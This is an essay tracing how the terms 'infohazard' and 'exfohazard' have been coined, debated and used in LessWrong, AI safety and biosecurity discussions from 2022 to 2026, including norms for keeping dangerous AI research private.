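Some readers saw no need for any of these words. One wrote that Bostrom's concept is simply "harmful info", which has as many syllables as "infohazard" and would be understood at once by most people. Another asked why people couldn't just say that spreading some information would be bad for the individual or the community.

"Harmful info" and "dangerous information" leave open who gets hurt, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about "infohazard". A plain sentence such as "this would be dangerous if many people knew it" is better. It needs no explanation, and is clearer to someone new to the subject than any of the proposed terms. Bostrom's defender in the thread partly agreed, but still found Bostrom's concept useful for analysis. A single word does save effort when people refer to the same thing many times, as in a written policy.

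Another version of this objection is that an exfohazard is just a kind of secret, so an existing word already covers it and Yudkowsky's separate categories begin to merge. A commenter on *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI Risk* took this view, and said that the confidentiality requested in the post was standard for any secret. The reply agreed in general but described a practical difference. An ordinary personal secret belongs partly to the person who tells it. It is sensitive because that person would be uncomfortable if it spread, so others understand that they need permission to repeat it. An exfohazard seems dangerous for objective reasons, so a listener who disagrees with those reasons may feel free to pass it on.

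Motive is another difference. In a separate discussion of Bostrom's term, a commenter thought its newest element was the idea of keeping quiet out of impartial concern for humankind. Academics are often secretive, but usually for selfish reasons, and their colleagues see this as a breach of academic ideals. The word "secret" covers both a result that a scientist hides in order to publish first and one hidden because it would help someone start an epidemic.

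"Secret" may still be the better word for some audiences. A commenter on *Some important insights about how to solve alignment will be dual use*, a post about AI safety research, recommended presenting exfohazards as secrets to people who would otherwise find the idea preposterous. The person they were addressing had mostly given up on such people and felt that tailoring the message to their biases would be manipulative. The commenter disagreed, arguing that people reframe a problem whenever they try to solve it, and that explaining something to another person is no different. On this view, both words can be accurate, and the choice between them depends on the listener.

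### Whether "exfohazard" works on its own

Two commenters doubted that "outfohazard" would ever become common. One said that "I think you mean out-fohazard" is an excellent retort to somebody who has just said "infohazard". Without that cue, the commenter would have to remember each time that "outfo" is a play on "info", and would resent it.

"Exfohazard" has a milder form of the same weakness. "Exfo" isn't a word either, and the wordplay still depends on reading the "in" of "information" as the opposite of "out". But English speakers know the pattern from "inhale" and "exhale", and the result looks more like an ordinary technical term. A later commenter under *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* used it often, so it evidently works for someone who has learned it. That commenter still lacked a word for material that doesn't harm people the way a basilisk supposedly does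 but comes close enough to distress unprepared readers.

Someone new to the word "exfohazard" can guess its meaning only by contrast with "infohazard", and the guess is right only if "infohazard" has Yudkowsky's narrow sense. Liu and Writer also explain the word by contrast, but they contrast it with "direct infohazard". They say an exfohazard is dangerous to a society in the way that a direct infohazard is dangerous to an individual, and they count both as types of infohazard. Their usage keeps Yudkowsky's new word but drops the restriction on "infohazard" that he had asked for in the title of his post.

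## Who has used "exfohazard" since 2022, and in what sense

An August 2026 copy of LessWrong's "Information Hazards" tag page lists 29 posts newer than Yudkowsky's proposal. The table groups their titles by the words they contain.

| Year | Only "infohazard" or a form of it | Only "exfohazard" or a form of it | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, after 15 July | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
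| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

A different author or organisation wrote each of the six "infohazard" titles. Thane Ruthenis wrote both "exfohazard" titles, and the Rational Animations video has both words in its title.

Nine titles under one tag can't show how common either word is. The earliest of the six "infohazard" posts, "Sexual Abuse attitudes might be infohazardous", came out four days after the proposal, and its author may not have seen it. Using "infohazard" in a title also doesn't mean that an author rejected Yudkowsky's advice, since he wanted to keep the word for information that harms the person who knows it, and this post may well use it that way. Titles also don't show which words appear in the body of a post. Tamsin Leake's 2024 post on AI research is one of the plainest cases of adoption, but it doesn't have "exfohazard" in its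 title and isn't on the list. The newest post on the list is from November 2025.

The tag's description defines "infohazard" in the broad sense, as true information that could harm people or other sentient beings if known. It gives one example of each kind: a formula for making cold fusion in a garage, and an idea that causes great mental harm. It doesn't mention "exfohazard", although a user edited the page as late as February 2024.

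### People who kept the old word

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its "Internal Infohazard Policy" on LessWrong two weeks after the proposal. The policy is long, so the company had probably chosen its wording before Yudkowsky's post appeared, and the title is weak evidence of what Conjecture thought of "exfohazard". But it gave other people a well-known document with "infohazard" in its name.

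In January 2023 the LessWrong user jimrandomh proposed a different distinction in *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards*. He thought real infohazards were fairly rare. Far more often, somebody has an idea that is probably false but would be dangerous if true, such as an untested insight into how to build a dangerous technology. There is a reason to keep quiet either way, because spreading a falsehood is mildly bad and spreading a dangerous truth is worse. But onlookers conclude from the silence that the idea must be true, or that the person keeping quiet is a fool for believing it. He suggested calling such ideas "infohazardous if true", or "fork hazards".

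His other example was acausal blackmail, the notion that an agent could threaten people it has no contact with, as long as they can imagine the threat. The best-known case is Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who foresaw it and didn't help to build it. Here the supposed victim is the person who knows. So in Yudkowsky's terms, the earlier example would be an exfohazard if true and this one an infohazard, but jimrandomh used "infohazard" for both. He didn't need the distinction, because he was asking whether the idea is true, which doesn't depend on who would get hurt.

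Some of the replies help explain why new terms fail. One commenter expected people to shorten "infohazardous if true" to "infohazardous", and preferred "conditional infohazard" because the qualifier comes first. By that reasoning, "exfohazard" is a well-built term, because people would notice if they dropped its first syllable. Another commenter doubted that asking unnamed people to change their wording would have much effect. Yudkowsky's title was also a request of this kind, but he had more readers than most people who make one.

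Almost six months after the proposal, a commenter under Yudkowsky's post reported that people mostly still used "infohazard" "the original way", and didn't know why. A later review, presumably Ray's, would date from around the turn of 2024, because LessWrong users review each year's posts at the end of the following year. She had found the post only a couple of weeks earlier and had never heard "exfohazard" or anything like it before. She added that "cognitohazard" had not caught on either. Ray had written about exactly this problem and followed how people in biosecurity talk, so she would probably have met the word if it had spread far by then. Another commenter under the same post said they used it "a lot".

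Both reports are believable if only a small group used the word, and other discussions from the period are consistent with that. On 22 December 2023, three days after Ruthenis's second post, the user Noosphere89 shared an essay on problems with the concept of an infohazard "as used by the LW community". Noosphere89's main complaint was that the concept encourages people to think that a few great individuals drive scientific progress. That objection makes sense only if it is about hiding socially dangerous knowledge, and the title treats "infohazard" as the community's normal word for such knowledge. In *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, MadHatter argued that any technology capable of destroying humanity would have some bottleneck that governments could regulate. The people who disagreed also used "infohazard" for dangers to everybody.

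### Ruthenis's rule for other people's exfohazards

Ruthenis first used the word in a title in December 2022, in "Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards". "Hyperexistential" usually describes a risk of something worse than extinction. A year later he proposed a rule about what alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, tell each other in confidence. He defined an exfohazard as information that isn't dangerous for an individual to know but becomes dangerous if widely known. His chief example was an insight that makes AI more capable.

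These researchers disagree deeply about where the danger lies. Suppose one of them confides an idea they fear is an exfohazard, but the listener finds it wrong, trivial or already familiar. The listener might feel free to write a post refuting it. Ruthenis asked what would happen if everyone behaved this way. Somebody's picture of the risk is roughly right, but nobody can be sure whose, and nearly everyone else finds it unconvincing. If people keep only the secrets they personally find dangerous, either the truly dangerous ideas leak or researchers stop confiding in anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

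He therefore proposed that people should not share information that someone else considers exfohazardous, even if they disagree. Taken literally, this would let a stranger forbid all talk of birds by declaring birds an exfohazard. So he added an exception for people who didn't learn the information only from other alignment researchers, because they already knew it or later worked it out independently. Telling such a person a dangerous idea doesn't make them any more likely to spread it.

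One commenter read the rule as giving everybody a veto. If Alice described her research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it was exfohazardous, the listener would have to keep quiet. The commenter called that a terrible policy, especially since some people think almost everything is exfohazardous. Ruthenis replied that he had phrased the rule badly and meant that only the person who shared the information can bind the listener, as another commenter, Tamsin (presumably Leake), had understood. The first commenter accepted this and offered a cleaner version, in which a listener who learns something from a person who thinks it exfohazardous must not tell anyone until the date the listener would otherwise have learned it. A reader on the AI Alignment Forum similarly suggested that someone who would have found the idea a week later should keep it secret for a week.

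Under the corrected rule, what a listener may share still depends on the speaker's fears. A researcher who confides a worthless trick for training AI systems can stop the listener from publicly explaining why it's worthless, and the escape clause doesn't help if the trick is new to the listener. Ruthenis evidently thought the rule was worth this drawback. He also admitted that it covers only spreading the idea. A listener could use the idea to speed up their own AI research, or half-consciously drift towards rediscovering it and then feel free to publish.

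Ruthenis's wording changed the concept. In his reply to Taylor, before he proposed the new word, Yudkowsky had specified *true* information that harms a group, but Ruthenis's phrase "exfohazardous on others' models" also covers claims that the listener thinks are nonsense. A year earlier, jimrandomh had described the same situation with the phrase "infohazardous if true". A speaker who uses that phrase signals uncertainty about the claim, whereas one who says "exfohazardous on Alice's model" reports what Alice believes without taking a position on it.

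### Leake and the publication of AI research

Leake (2024) went much further in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, writing on 2 May that "basically all" ideas and research about AI are potentially exfohazardous. She expected a published insight to help people trying to build a superintelligence of any kind more than those trying to build a safe one, because the first group is larger and has far more money and equipment. She therefore wanted researchers to ask before publishing whether an idea helps alignment *more* than it helps AI capabilities, and she thought the answer was almost never yes. She thought they should share their ideas privately with people they trust, but as there was no good way to do this yet, she suggested that they keep the ideas to themselves.

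Leake also applied the word to ideas that are already public. She wrote that drawing attention to such an idea is an exfohazard if the world is better off when people think about it less, and that in many contexts the very concept of AI is an exfohazard. This is nearly the same as Bostrom's attention hazard. Yudkowsky compared a world where nobody knows something with a world where everybody does, so his proposal doesn't clearly cover a fact that everybody knows but some people are neglecting.

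Most of the commenters disagreed with her. The user leogao thought that high-level ideas have little value to AI developers, who already have too many and mainly need to know which ones work. If so, few unpublished ideas are dangerous, and calling nearly all of them potentially exfohazardous doesn't help a researcher find the few that are. Another critic argued that people can't do their best thinking under paranoid secrecy, and asked whether Charles Babbage should have kept quiet as well. This critic wrote of "infohazard concerns", although the post used "exfohazard" throughout.

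A 2023 LessWrong post about prosaic alignment research, which works with roughly the kinds of AI system that already exist, similarly uses both words. Its author advised researchers to consider the worst uses of their ideas before publishing, and recommended something like Conjecture's "infohazard policy". In a later note, the author withdrew strong support for the post because they had been too new to the field to judge how "exfohazardous" research could be. The note credits a criticism by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The comments include the same criticism, that a beginner's first work is very unlikely to matter and that fear of doing harm leaves many newcomers anxious and unable to publish anything.

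The author's change of mind suggests that exfohazards are usually harder to judge than infohazards. To decide whether a result is an exfohazard, someone has to predict what thousands of strangers will do with it, while a person who sees a spoiler warning only has to decide whether they want to know the ending.

"Exfohazard" also appears occasionally in comments. Under a post about why insights into alignment may be dual-use, one person noted that the author had written "infohazard" and must have meant "exfohazard", the only such correction found. Under *publishing alignment research and infohazards*, a commenter wrote that AI risk would fall as more people came to understand the concept, and explained "exfohazard" as a quicker way to say "information that should not be leaked". Another commenter there was worried about the same leaks but used the other word, asking how anyone could keep "infohazards"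 from the intelligence services of rival superpowers.

### How the meaning has shifted

| Who | What "exfohazard" covers | Effect on the person who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Information that does net harm if many people know it | Helpful on average |
| Ruthenis, 2023 | Information that becomes dangerous if widely known, including claims the listener doubts | Not dangerous |
| Leake, 2024 | Potentially almost all AI research, and attention to ideas already public | Not specified |
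| Liu and Writer, 2025 | Information that would let someone harm others, including trade secrets | Harm falls mainly on others |

Ruthenis's definition differs slightly from Yudkowsky's and is arguably better. Yudkowsky described information that *helps* the average hearer, but few people would gain anything from reading the smallpox genome, his own example, so Ruthenis's "not dangerous" fits it better.

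The commenter's phrase, "information that should not be leaked", changes the meaning more. It describes a decision about the information rather than a harm, so it applies to a weapon design, a friend's medical history and next year's exam paper.

Liu and Writer changed the word's apparent origin as well as its meaning. They say their video is about "information hazards (infohazards) and external information hazards (exfohazards)", which makes "exfohazard" look like an abbreviation of Sandberg's term. That explanation is much easier to follow than a pun on "in-fo" and "out-fo", and people who learn the word from the video will probably remember it that way. But Sandberg's term covers more than Yudkowsky's. It seems to include the code for a neighbour's burglar alarm, although the code endangers only one household and Yudkowsky would call it a secret.

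Some of their examples are close to Yudkowsky's, such as a scenario from an earlier video in which aliens teach humanity to make antimatter bombs from household objects, and knowledge that would make it easier to build a rogue AI. Trade secrets are the exception. Including them brings back the problem localdeity saw in Bostrom's definition, because a company could correctly call whatever it hides from competitors an exfohazard.

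The video treats exfohazards as a kind of infohazard. This may be the easiest usage for newcomers, who can keep using "infohazard" as Bostrom did and add "exfohazard" when they need to be specific. But it doesn't achieve Yudkowsky's aim, because a listener who hears only "infohazard" still can't tell who is in danger.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The latest clear use of "exfohazard" found is in the February 2025 video. A search of research preprints turned up no paper containing the word, but the search engine matches by meaning as well as spelling and could easily have missed one. The word was also not found in biosecurity papers or AI companies' public statements.

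Research papers still use the older term. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a procedure for "infohazard adjudication", to decide when researchers may withhold part of their results. A committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside expert, and the publication would name them all. The procedure is meant to keep an exception for infohazards from becoming a cover for "selective opacity". localdeity had the same fear in 2022 and hoped that suspicion of the word would deter dishonest people. A named committee seems a stronger protection, and it would work just as well whatever people called the information.

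The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts "information hazards" in quotation marks and explains them as information that may be harmful to share. Its example is research on whether AI helps people develop weapons, where publishing the results might even break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The report is evidently written for policymakers who may not know the 2011 term, let alone the one coined on a forum in 2022.

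Biosecurity researchers also use other terms. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can bring people with little biology training up to expert level or beyond. Its impact statement calls this finding an "attention hazard", citing Bostrom. Leake would presumably have called it an exfohazard. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of questions for testing whether AI models refuse dangerous requests about biology, uses "hazardous information" and "dual-use research of concern", a standard phrase for legitimate science with serious potential for misuse. It distinguishes between rare knowledge linked to catastrophe, research that approved scientists should be able to access, and harmless biology.

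That sorting suggests why biosecurity has had little use for Yudkowsky's word. Almost everything dangerous in the field is dangerous to other people, so nobody needs a term for that. The hard questions are how dangerous a piece of knowledge is and who should have access to it, and the word "exfohazard" doesn't help answer either. The EA Forum's record of posts on the topic, which runs to mid-2024, likewise includes titles about "information hazards" in AI-driven biorisk and "infohazard governance" in biosecurity.

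The usual phrase in computer security is "responsible disclosure", which means that whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, and warns the public if they take too long. In autumn 2026 the LessWrong user Random Developer asked what to do about flaws that nobody can fix, since the custom assumes that somebody can. Such a flaw closely fits Yudkowsky's description of an exfohazard, but the post opens with "responsible disclosure", even though "exfohazard" began on the same forum.

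A case from December 2026 comes closer still. While testing unreleased models, researchers at two AI companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Knowing how to exploit them wouldn't hurt the person who knows, and could enrich a thief, but everyone who depends on the affected systems would suffer if the methods spread. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had "restricted access to these findings" and were not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They didn't use "information hazard", "infohazard" or "exfohazard". They were writing for the public and had good reason to avoid jargon, so their staff may talk differently among themselves. Still, their plain words explained what they were withholding without suggesting that the danger was mystical.
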